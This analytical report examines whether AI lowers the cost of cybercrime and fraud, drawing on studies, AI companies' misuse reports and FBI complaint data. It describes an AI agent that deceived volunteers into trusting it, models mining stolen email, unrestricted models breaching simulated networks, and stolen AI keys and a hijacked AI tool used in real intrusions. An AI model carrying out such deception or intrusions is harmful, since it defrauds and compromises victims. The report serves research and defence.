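In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from the compounds in Southeast Asia where gangs run these scams, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for victims and won their trust, mostly by following scripts. The remaining 13% extracted the money, laundered it and managed the business. The other inputs are cheap. A copy of a fake investment website costs little more than $200.

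To test whether AI could do the scripted work, the researchers had volunteers chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought both were human. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished, and they reported more trust in the AI than in the human on a combined scale (p = 0.007). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four).

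The volunteers sent at least 70% of their messages to the AI, and several said it was a good listener. It also recovered easily from mistakes such as forgetting a volunteer's name.

A difference of six people is weak evidence for a specific number, and the comparison wasn't quite fair. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so the volunteers may have just preferred one of the apps. The human partners were university staff who chatted as part of their jobs, without a real scammer's months of practice or fear of punishment. Volunteers also had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner, whereas real targets can stop replying, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than investing savings. The trial does show that an AI agent can keep up a friendship for a week without being found out, which is much of what the 87% do.

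Even so, insiders said that gangs hadn't automated the whole conversation, mainly because trafficked workers cost less than a model. If criminals adopt AI first where labour takes up most of the revenue, as predicted, romance-baiting is a much weaker candidate than its number of workers suggests, because the gangs pay hardly any wages. However, all 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that staff used ChatGPT daily, for instance to translate messages and draft replies, so gangs were using AI to get more out of their workers before using it to replace them.

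If AI agents do the chatting, each conversation costs less, so gangs should also be able to keep less promising contacts. Workers ask new contacts about their job, age and investment experience, and the team drops people who seem poor or sceptical. This is the sorting that Herley described.

Gangs would then be limited by the work that people still do. Insiders consistently said that senior staff take over victims for the final extraction, because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. If AI took over all the scripted chatting in the Myanmar division, about 39 people would remain, and the division could grow only as fast as they could handle victims and launder money. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing the final extraction.

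### Searching stolen email

Stolen files are worth little to a criminal who can't find the valuable parts. Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models search for them in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, but nearly a third of its hits were false alarms. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct, but it cost between $60 and $100.

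Carlini and colleagues calculate that the model is worth the money if each extra password it finds is worth more than $0.40, or each extra credit card number more than $4.48. The threshold for cards is higher because the model found fewer extra cards for the same money. Both figures assume that weeding out false alarms costs nothing, which favours the conventional tool. People email fewer passwords now than they did in Enron's time, so a modern archive would probably yield less.

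The models could also find secrets that no conventional tool looks for. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to, it correctly identified one extramarital affair. Searching the whole archive this way would have cost several thousand dollars, which is a lot for one secret, particularly since the experiment can't show how much the employee would have paid to keep the affair secret.

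Carlini and colleagues also tested their prediction that AI would make obscure software worth attacking. For $270, a model examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and reported 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 in model fees, plus the cost of checking 18 reports. Even companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for reports of similar flaws, so the researchers concluded that attacking the extensions was probably not yet worthwhile.

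### Breaking into a network

AI models have improved much more at intrusion than these 2025 results suggest. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy had stronger security controls, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

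GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the average US wage, $168 pays for less than five hours of human work, and a skilled intruder would probably charge more.

The test conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results show what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model against an unmonitored network.

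The price of a run would be trivial for a ransomware gang. At 2025 payment rates, a victim who receives a ransom demand is worth about $17,000 to the gang on average. The AI Security Institute says its simulations start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network, which a gang can buy from an access broker for about $671. A foothold and a run would together cost about $840, so the gang would cover these costs even if real defenders stopped 19 of every 20 attempts before a ransom demand.

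Victims' refusal to pay would still limit ransomware income, so it would not necessarily rise sharply. The result matters more for intrusions that used to require many hours of expert work, or for victims who could pay only a few thousand dollars.

### Falling prices

The 2025 break-even prices are out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The table applies that rate to the Enron test and keeps the conventional scan at $1.50.

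| Time after the test | Cost of the model's search | Break-even value of a password | Break-even value of a card |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | $60–100 | $0.40 | $4.48 |
| 1 year | $4.60–7.70 | 2–3 cents | 24–28 cents |
| 18 months | $1.30–2.10 | Less than 1 cent | Less than 3 cents |
| 2 years | $0.36–0.59 | None | None |

After two years the model costs less than the conventional tool, so a criminal would use it even if the extra passwords were worthless. If costs have fallen at that rate in the roughly 18 months since the test, finding the affair would now cost around $100 instead of several thousand dollars, and finding a serious flaw in a browser extension would cost about $2 instead of $90, not counting human checking.

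A benchmark average may not apply to finding passwords in emails. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At the slowest of these rates, the model's search would still cost $10 to $17 after 18 months, and a password would have to be worth about 6 cents. But Carlini and colleagues have some direct evidence of a fast decline. On the same emails, GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

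Cheaper models change little where the model's fee is already a small share of the attacker's revenue. In the phishing estimates, an email brings in $1.73 and costs 5 cents apart from human time, so a free model would raise the margin by about 3%. The model's price matters most for jobs that require a lot of reading and rarely turn up anything valuable, such as searching ordinary people's files or examining obscure software. These attacks should become profitable next if cheaper attempts do lead attackers to smaller targets.

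Falling prices also weaken the reason insiders gave for keeping trafficked workers. Most of the insiders were interviewed in 2024 and 2025, and a model as good as the one in the romance trial should now cost a small fraction of what it did then. Gangs may not need to pay a provider at all. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the most capable models.

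### What the experiments leave out

Cash-out is the largest omission. In one test, Carlini and colleagues had a model fill in a $500 transfer on a bank's website, which it did for about $3 in fees. But the bank asks customers to confirm payments to new recipients separately, so a thief would have got nothing. Even if the transfer had been confirmed, the thief would have needed a mule. The experiment shows that AI can do the clerical part of a theft cheaply, but it gives no estimate of k, the share that the thief keeps.

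The studies also lack live defenders, although two tested filters. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it caught 97% of the phishing with no false alarms. If a filter stopped that many of the AI-written emails, attackers would lose money, because each would bring in less than the 5 cents it costs to produce and send. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15%, which no email provider would accept. Attackers can also test their messages first, as the researchers did when they kept rewriting their control email until every email program they tried let it through.

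Filters do much worse when the messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 conversations for each of several scams and ran them through three filters that AI companies offer to developers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of fake tax demands and 76% of online-shopping scams. None of the three filters correctly identified any romance-baiting conversations, because these contain only friendly talk until money comes up. The odds of detection therefore differ greatly between crimes, so a single value of q from one experiment can't be used for all of them.

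The experiments also can't show how AI affects the chance of arrest. Gressel and colleagues point out that software needs no compound for the police to raid, so the chance could fall. But they cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting scams, so it may have little room to fall. Criminals who use a commercial model might also leave records with the provider, which would raise their risk.

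Finally, a method that works in a laboratory may not appeal to criminals, as Hughes and colleagues argued in general terms. The phishing trial's profit table, for example, assumes that an ordinary spammer spends 15 minutes on each email, but real spammers write a message once and send it to millions. Without that writing time, and at the trial's click rate, ordinary spam would earn about 36 cents per email and appear very profitable. A gang that already has a cheap method would compare AI with that method, not with an expert who spends half an hour on each victim. The upfront cost of building or buying a tool could also delay the switch, as it seems to have done for mass attackers who kept their old exploits.

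## Where AI misuse has been observed

Spammers and small-time online fraudsters took up AI early, mostly to produce text and pictures. By 2026, skilled hackers were also using it to do much of the work of breaking into computer systems. The evidence comes from email filters, criminal forums and AI companies' investigations of their own users. Each source covers only part of what criminals do, so the apparent order of adoption could partly reflect where researchers were able to look.

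### Spam and business email

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda Networks looked for AI-written messages among hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. In April 2025, AI wrote at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise messages, according to *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025).

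Nobody can tell for certain whether AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers tested the detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People had almost certainly written these emails themselves, so any that a detector flagged counted as false alarms. The researchers also generated emails with language models and measured how many each detector missed.

Suppose AI wrote a share s of the emails, and a detector catches a share r of those but also wrongly flags a share e of the emails that people wrote. Then

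**flagged share = s × r + (1 − s) × e.**

The researchers based their estimates on the most precise of three detectors, which keeps the share of human-written emails wrongly flagged as AI small. The flagged share is then roughly the true AI-written share multiplied by the fraction of AI-written emails the detector catches. This is less than the true share because no detector catches everything. For example, using invented rates, if the detector caught 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones, a flagged share of 51% would mean that AI had written about 63% of the emails. The estimate is a lower bound as long as the detector misses more AI-written emails than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

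That condition could fail if people's own writing has come to sound more like a chatbot's since 2022, because the detectors would then raise more false alarms than they did on the old emails. This would matter more for the 14% than for the 51%. The percentages also count emails, not criminals, so one big spammer who adopts AI can shift the total. All three detectors showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's launch, which suggests the shares are higher now than in April 2025.

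The greater use of AI in spam than in business email compromise may still fit the prediction that criminals adopt AI first where labour takes up most of the revenue. Posing as a company's supplier does take more work, because it requires research on that company, while a spammer writes a message once and sends it to millions. But the research costs little compared with the payment a successful impostor can divert. Margins in spam are so thin that a small improvement could decide whether a campaign pays.

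Still, labour is only a small part of the spammer's problem, which is thin margins. Wang reports that attackers use AI mainly to correct their language and to test different versions of a message, while their tactics, such as creating urgency, have hardly changed. These uses make a message more effective without saving much work. Varied wording can also help emails get past filters that look for repeated text. If mail servers had accepted 36% of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails instead of 24%, sales would have risen by half at the same sending cost. The email data therefore support a looser version of the prediction, in which criminals with thin margins adopt AI first, whether it saves them labour or brings in more sales.

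Measurement error may explain part of the gap. Business email compromise messages can be only a line or two long, which leaves a detector little text to analyze. But if AI had written 51% of these messages too, the detector would have missed almost three quarters of the AI-written ones. The researchers' tests on their own AI-written emails should have revealed a failure that large.

### What criminals tell each other

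To find out whether criminals use AI for anything besides writing emails, Hughes and colleagues searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from plain-language instructions with little attention to the code. The search returned 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025.

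Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates and another 300 across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern vibe coding. The model's selection made the community look absorbed in AI coding, but the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions to get a better sense of the forums.

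AI had caught on mainly in schemes that earn very little each time and need huge volume to pay:

- Search spammers fill websites with AI-written articles to attract visitors and earn advertising money. One forum user suggested copying a list of local doctors and having a model turn it into hundreds of pages of sentences, because search engines penalise pages of raw data.
- People who run fake social media accounts use AI to make them look less like bots.
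- Some romance scammers, and people who pose as women in paid sexual chats, use it to handle more conversations or to clone a voice.
- Others sell AI-written e-books. Small schemes of this kind often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week.

Even these uses took a lot of human work, since people had to edit the text and pace their posts to avoid bans.

Novices gained little from AI models. Many asked for free access to "dark AI" products such as WormGPT, which sellers advertised as chatbots without restrictions, but hardly anyone reported success with them. The developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced programmers, who already knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes, saved time on ordinary code. A beginner who can't tell which part of a program is broken can't easily get a model to fix it, and ready-made attack scripts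 were already available. Users also complained that tricks for getting round models' restrictions soon stopped working. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover new software flaws or to improve malware significantly.

Silence on a forum is hard to interpret, because people who find a profitable method have good reason to keep it to themselves. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would have led somebody to sell tools or tutorials, as happened with earlier innovations. That is plausible for methods that many people can copy. But when talk about AI-written articles declined after an early peak, the researchers took this as a sign that the method had matured and worked well. So they treat silence as a sign of success for AI-written articles and of failure for AI hacking. The difference is that discussions of AI-written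 articles had an early phase when people swapped tips and reported results, while discussions of AI hacking did not.

The forums are also open to anyone. Closed gangs, which probably commit the more profitable crimes, don't need to discuss their methods there.

### AI coding becomes ordinary

Hughes and colleagues extended their data to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had begun using Claude for vibe coding on a large scale early that year, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. The forum users mostly used it to write the ordinary software that a criminal business needs. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, while skilled users complained about maintaining its messy code. Forum users used AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, mainly for dull jobs such as maintenance and running bots.

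The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier period. The researchers read 575 threads, but a language model had picked 548 of them, and the researchers had already found that this kind of selection exaggerates the importance of AI coding. However, a separate count of threads that mention Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. The number of threads matching any of the search terms grew by about 77,000 in seven months, compared with 98,000 in the previous three years, though some of this growth may reflect a more complete archive.

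Most of these people didn't get rich by using AI. A typical poster announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. Freelance programmers reported falling prices, and some people supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI coding had become standard and gave nobody much of an advantage. Herley and Florêncio's fishing model implies the same result once everyone has the same cheaper tool.

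Search spammers showed an earlier sign of saturation. From 2024, they complained that Google's AI summaries and chatbots were taking away their visitors. They responded by using AI to publish more pages, each of which earned less. Romance scammers had a similar problem, as some potential victims turned to chatbots for company and others grew suspicious of anyone who might be a chatbot. Some scammers held fewer, more personal conversations and charged more for them, rather than increasing their output as the spammers had. One forum user advised another to advertise that a real woman would answer and to charge more for it.

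These complaints are consistent with attackers competing for a limited pool of victims, but they contain no reliable figures on how much attackers stole. People whose income has fallen are also more likely to post about it than people who are doing well, so the complaints aren't enough to determine whether the total stolen rose or fell.

### What AI companies see

AI companies can read what criminals type into their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. An earlier OpenAI case study, *Scam operations* (2025), covers fraud networks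 that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

| Crime | Victims | Steps AI helped with | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | Software and technology firms, an airline, an energy company, a retailer | Finding leaked passwords, exploring networks, copying data | Anthropic |
| Data theft and extortion by a Russian-speaking intruder | Hotel-booking and financial technology firms, then AI companies | Scouting targets, testing for flaws | Anthropic |
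| Fake dating apps | App users, mainly in the US | Building the apps, chatting with users | Anthropic |
| Fake dating agency | Young men in Indonesia | Writing messages, partly through an automated chatbot | OpenAI |
| Online fraud networks | Members of the public | Scripts, impersonation, translation, replies to victims | OpenAI |

The ShinyHunters cases are the best evidence that AI has changed intrusion. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. This scan and a search for software developers' keys led to most of the break-ins that Anthropic linked to that operator. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

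The scanning of 1.8 million apps fits the prediction that cheaper attacks reach more obscure targets, but an obscure app can be valuable because it contains a key that may open a much larger company's systems. The group's victims included an airline with tens of millions of passenger records and a technology provider that lost over a terabyte of data. Attackers can thus search widely and still make their money from the most lucrative victims.

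Criminals don't always pay for the AI they use. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole access keys for AI services from their victims and used one key to run further attacks for about three weeks. The Russian-speaking intruder, who had once demanded $1.5 million to $2.5 million for stolen data, later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, partly to get such keys. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't pay the model's fee for each attempt, and the attack looks like the key owner's activity. However, keys take effort to find and stop working when the owner notices.

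Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". This is hard to reconcile with the forum study, in which novices had no success. But the two sources cover different people, and Anthropic's cases include suspected members of an established extortion group, who are hardly novices. Most of Anthropic's cases are also more recent than the main forum data, and a few striking successes don't show how many unskilled people tried and failed.

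In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI wrote that criminals "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new abilities to attack. By then it had disrupted more than 40 networks in under two years. The company's 2026 report of the same name adds that criminals usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models for different steps, so no single AI company sees the whole operation.

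A larger Anthropic dataset reduces the problem of hand-picked stories but has its own selection bias. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure is a poor measure of how common malware is among all criminal uses, because a company searching for cyber misuse looks for malware requests and is much less likely to catch a scammer who asks for a polite email in Indonesian.

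*OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to run them. This ratio doesn't show how the benefits compare with the harm, because a scammer can use one request to produce a script for thousands of victims, while someone checking for a scam usually protects only themselves. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises.

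| Source of evidence | Covers best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Email filters | Mass emails with enough text to classify | Messages that get past the filter, phone calls, chats |
| Open forums | Small operators looking for tips or customers | Closed gangs, methods that people keep secret |
| AI companies' case reports | Large or unusual operations on the company's own models | Routine misuse, other companies' models, models on criminals' own computers |
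| Accounts banned for cyber misuse | Requests that look like hacking | Requests that look innocent, such as translation |

### Why spam and chat came first

These biases suggest that spam leaves more evidence than other crimes, which surely explains part of the pattern apart from any economic cause. Filters collect spam by the million, while nobody collects the messages a gang uses to manage its money mules. But the email researchers compared two crimes through the same filter and still found a large gap. Hughes and colleagues, who could compare many crimes on the same forums, found lively discussion of AI for search spam and almost none of AI for running botnets, denial-of-service attacks or cash-out, although forum users had long discussed these businesses openly.

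Prior automation is a more serious rival explanation. Search spammers and bot operators already had templates, fake accounts and software for posting in bulk, so they could add a text generator with little effort. Hughes and colleagues lean towards this view. An explanation based on labour costs predicts much the same pattern here, because writing thousands of web pages by hand would cost more than the pages earn.

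Denial-of-service businesses were also highly automated, but their operators showed little interest in AI before 2026, so automation alone can't explain interest in AI. Labour costs don't explain this case well either, since somebody has to do the tedious work of maintaining the servers. The most likely reason is that models could write well long before they could reliably maintain a server. When agents improved, forum users started giving them maintenance work. A forecast based on labour costs must therefore also predict which kinds of labour AI will be able to do, and the profit formula can't be used to predict that.

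Mistakes also do attackers less harm in spam than in business email compromise, where a clumsy message can alert the victim. This would produce the same gap between the two crimes as thin margins do, and the email data are consistent with both explanations.

The fake dating apps provide a better test of the labour explanation. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 of them and told users that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who paid for in-app coins to keep chatting. A person writing one message a minute would need about 39,000 hours to write that many. At the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing, the labour would cost $215,000, or up to $8.60 per user. An app that earned less than that per user over the two weeks couldn't have paid people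 to write the messages.

Romance-baiting gangs hold similar conversations but take far more from each victim, and insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation. As the prediction implies, the studio, whose takings couldn't cover human labour, automated almost completely, while the gangs, whose labour was nearly free, used AI as an aid. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the studio employed software developers and had better models than most of the gangs in the interviews.

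The studio still needed people for some of the work. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. The studio also had to hide its payment system from Apple's and Google's reviewers. Collecting payment and proving that somebody was real remained the difficult steps, much as the prediction about expensive steps implies.

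### The PHP2Shell flaws

Two attacks in the autumn of 2026 test whether this pattern holds outside fraud. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws called PHP2Shell. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes.

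Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP2Shell bug on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire (2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked (Constantin (2026), *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Experts told Greig (2026) that most of the attack code in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*). Some of the early attempts came from botnets looking for more machines to take over.

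The first known successes were few and mostly by skilled attackers. One security company had seen at least six by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company described a suspected Chinese campaign that compromised 24 firewalls in four countries (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). The attackers in that campaign had adapted their code to one type of firewall and needed a second flaw, in the Linux operating system, to take full control.

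The cost per attempt was very low, so attackers made millions of attempts, but the chance of success was close to zero. The expensive step was turning a known flaw into an attack that worked on real servers. This fits the prediction that growth stops at whatever step stays expensive. But a forecaster relying on the merchant-account campaign or on ransomware would have named the wrong step, because the limit was cash-out in the first case and victims' willingness to pay in the second.

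The success rate was low partly because the attack was difficult and partly because defenders responded quickly. Website owners worldwide rushed to install the fixes and Japanese banks went offline, which made the attack less profitable within days. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the attackers used AI. The flaws therefore mainly show what happens after AI helps to find a serious weakness, and in the first week defenders benefited more than attackers.

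A week or so is also too short to test the prediction about small targets. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, as Arghire notes, and mass attackers have typically kept using the same exploits for about 600 days. If somebody develops a reliable attack, neglected small websites will probably be the last to install the fixes and could be attacked for years.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance, more than seven times what Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs in 2025. The previous record for a cryptocurrency theft was $1.4 billion. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korean hackers.

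The attackers prepared for months, according to Binance's investigation. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*) to reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's digital wallets (EconoTimes, 2026, *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign*).

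Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blames employees' use of AI to write software. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (2026) that the hijacked AI tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. In both accounts, the relevant AI belonged to the victim and gave the attackers another way in, rather than making their labour cheaper.

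Cheaper labour would hardly have changed the profit from the theft of about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency. If 50 people paid $100,000 a year had worked on it for six months, their pay would have come to $2.5 million, or 0.04% of the amount stolen. The case fits the prediction that the largest losses stay where payoffs are high and cash-out is easy, though cash-out may not have been easy here. According to *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, Binance said that $2.85 billion of the affected assets had been frozen or intercepted. If that is right, the thieves lost control of about 45% of the haul, but the remaining $3.5 billion would still be the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

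The theft also shows how much any estimate of AI's share of losses depends on what counts as AI misuse. The whole $6.3 billion could count, because the attackers deliberately used a company's hijacked AI tool to steal from it. Someone who counts only losses that would not have happened without AI might put the figure at zero, since the attackers spent months inside Binance's systems and might have found another way to the wallets. The same choice would change a count of incidents by only one.

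## Testing the predictions on fraud complaints

In 2025 the FBI began counting complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364, or 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints. Reported losses in these complaints were $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. The FBI breaks these figures down by type of crime, which allows a rough test of whether AI appears where the economic models predict.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, but only 41% of losses overall. If its share of AI-related losses had matched its share of other losses, the figure would have been about $370 million.

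### Ranking the crime types

One category can't show whether a model works, so the test should rank them all. The FBI lists 26 types, of which 24 are usable. "Other" isn't a single crime, and the FBI didn't count charity fraud separately in 2024. Four rankings serve as forecasts:

- **Payoff:** the average loss per complaint in 2024. Using the previous year's figure keeps the outcome out of the forecast.
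- **Labour:** whether criminals usually have to keep up a conversation with each victim. Seven types qualify: investment, romance, employment, tech support, government impersonation, lottery and advance-fee fraud.
- **Cash-out:** the share of 2025 losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency, since banks can't reverse cryptocurrency payments.
- **Persistence baseline:** total losses in 2024.

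The labour ranking is the weakest of these. The FBI has no data on criminals' costs, so the split is a judgement, made after the AI figures came out.

| Crime type | Losses, 2024 ($m) | Loss per complaint, 2024 | Cryptocurrency share of losses, 2025 | AI share of complaints, 2025 | AI-related losses, 2025 ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6,571 | $137,100 | 84% | 5.97% | 632.0 |
| Business email compromise | 2,770 | $129,200 | 3% | 0.55% | 30.3 |
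| Tech support | 1,465 | $40,700 | 57% | 1.20% | 19.5 |
| Romance and confidence | 672 | $37,500 | 42% | 2.70% | 19.0 |
| Personal data breach | 1,453 | $22,400 | 71% | 1.78% | 18.8 |
| Employment | 264 | $13,200 | 79% | 2.80% | 12.6 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 70 | $360 | 51% | 0.42% | 10.3 |
| Counterfeiting and intellectual property | 9 | $5,500 | 15% | 2.64% | 10.1 |
| Government impersonation | 406 | $23,400 | 35% | 0.80% | 7.1 |
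| Lottery and inheritance | 102 | $27,700 | 15% | 0.96% | 4.5 |
| Data breach | 365 | $113,900 | 22% | 1.51% | 4.3 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 785 | $15,800 | 15% | 1.08% | 3.7 |
| Extortion | 143 | $1,700 | 52% | 1.98% | 2.9 |
| Real estate | 174 | $18,500 | 9% | 0.93% | 2.7 |
| Card and check fraud | 200 | $15,500 | 5% | 0.74% | 1.8 |
| Identity theft | 174 | $8,100 | 9% | 1.45% | 1.6 |
| Advance fee | 102 | $14,400 | 43% | 1.35% | 1.6 |
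| Harassment and stalking | 11 | $910 | 17% | 3.54% | 1.4 |
| Malware | 1 | $3,100 | 81% | 4.70% | 1.2 |
| Botnet | 9 | $15,100 | 0.4% | 1.68% | 0.7 |
| SIM swap | 26 | $26,500 | 25% | 1.44% | 0.013 |
| Threats of violence | 2 | $1,400 | 78% | 1.97% | 0.010 |
| Overpayment | 21 | $7,900 | 28% | 0.59% | 0.005 |
| Ransomware | 12 | $4,000 | 53% | 0.44% | 0 |

A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each crime's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For the persistence baseline and AI-related losses the sum is 524, and with 24 categories the correlation is

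**1 − (6 × 524)/(24 × (24² − 1)) = 0.77.**

The other correlations are calculated the same way, with an adjustment for ties in the labour ranking. All of them are new calculations from the FBI's figures.

| Forecast | Correlation with AI share of complaints | Correlation with AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Labour | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Cash-out | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Persistence baseline | −0.10 | 0.77 |

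### Predicting the losses

The baseline predicted AI-related losses better than any of the economic rankings. It has an arithmetical advantage because AI-related losses are total losses multiplied by the share that involves AI. The ranking of total losses hardly changed between 2024 and 2025 (correlation 0.96), so a large category will rank near the top in AI-related losses unless its AI share is tiny. Business email compromise ranks second even though only one in 183 of its complaints mentions AI.

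The payoff ranking also put investment fraud first and business email compromise second. The prediction that the largest losses stay where payoffs are high implies this order, but a forecaster could have predicted it without an economic model.

The baseline did much worse on amounts. Investment fraud made up 40% of losses in 2024, which implies about $354 million in AI-related investment fraud losses, little more than half the actual figure. The economic models give a reason to expect investment fraud to lead, but they don't predict the amount.

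Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 83% of AI-related losses, compared with 54% of all losses. Most of this gap arises because investment fraud makes up a large share of AI-related losses, so the full gap can't be counted as support for the prediction about cash-out. If AI-related losses in each crime type had involved cryptocurrency as often as that type's losses in general, the 83% figure would have been about 74%.

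Business email compromise is the main reason the cash-out ranking predicts losses so badly. It pays extremely well without cryptocurrency, although moving the money through banks is risky. In March 2025 a buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million meant for a property to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the bank freeze it. The account's owner was a victim of another scam, and criminals had told the owner to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and the earlier freeze helped the banks recall the money. The criminals were probably short of accounts, since they directed the $6 million to one that a bank had already frozen.

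### Predicting the AI share

None of the four rankings clearly predicts which crimes have a high AI share. With 24 categories, chance produces a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about one time in twenty. The best result, 0.39 for cash-out, falls just short of that, and testing four rankings makes a result that high more likely to occur by chance. The two outcomes, money and AI share, have a correlation of only 0.13, so a forecast that is right about money can easily be wrong about the AI share.

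The labour ranking is the relevant test of the models and, like the payoff ranking, it predicts the AI share poorly. The median AI share is 1.4% for the seven conversational crimes and 1.5% for the other 17. Counting business email compromise and extortion as conversational too would lower the correlation from 0.17 to 0.11. The models don't imply that the payoff ranking should predict the AI share, since a larger payoff makes labour a smaller part of revenue.

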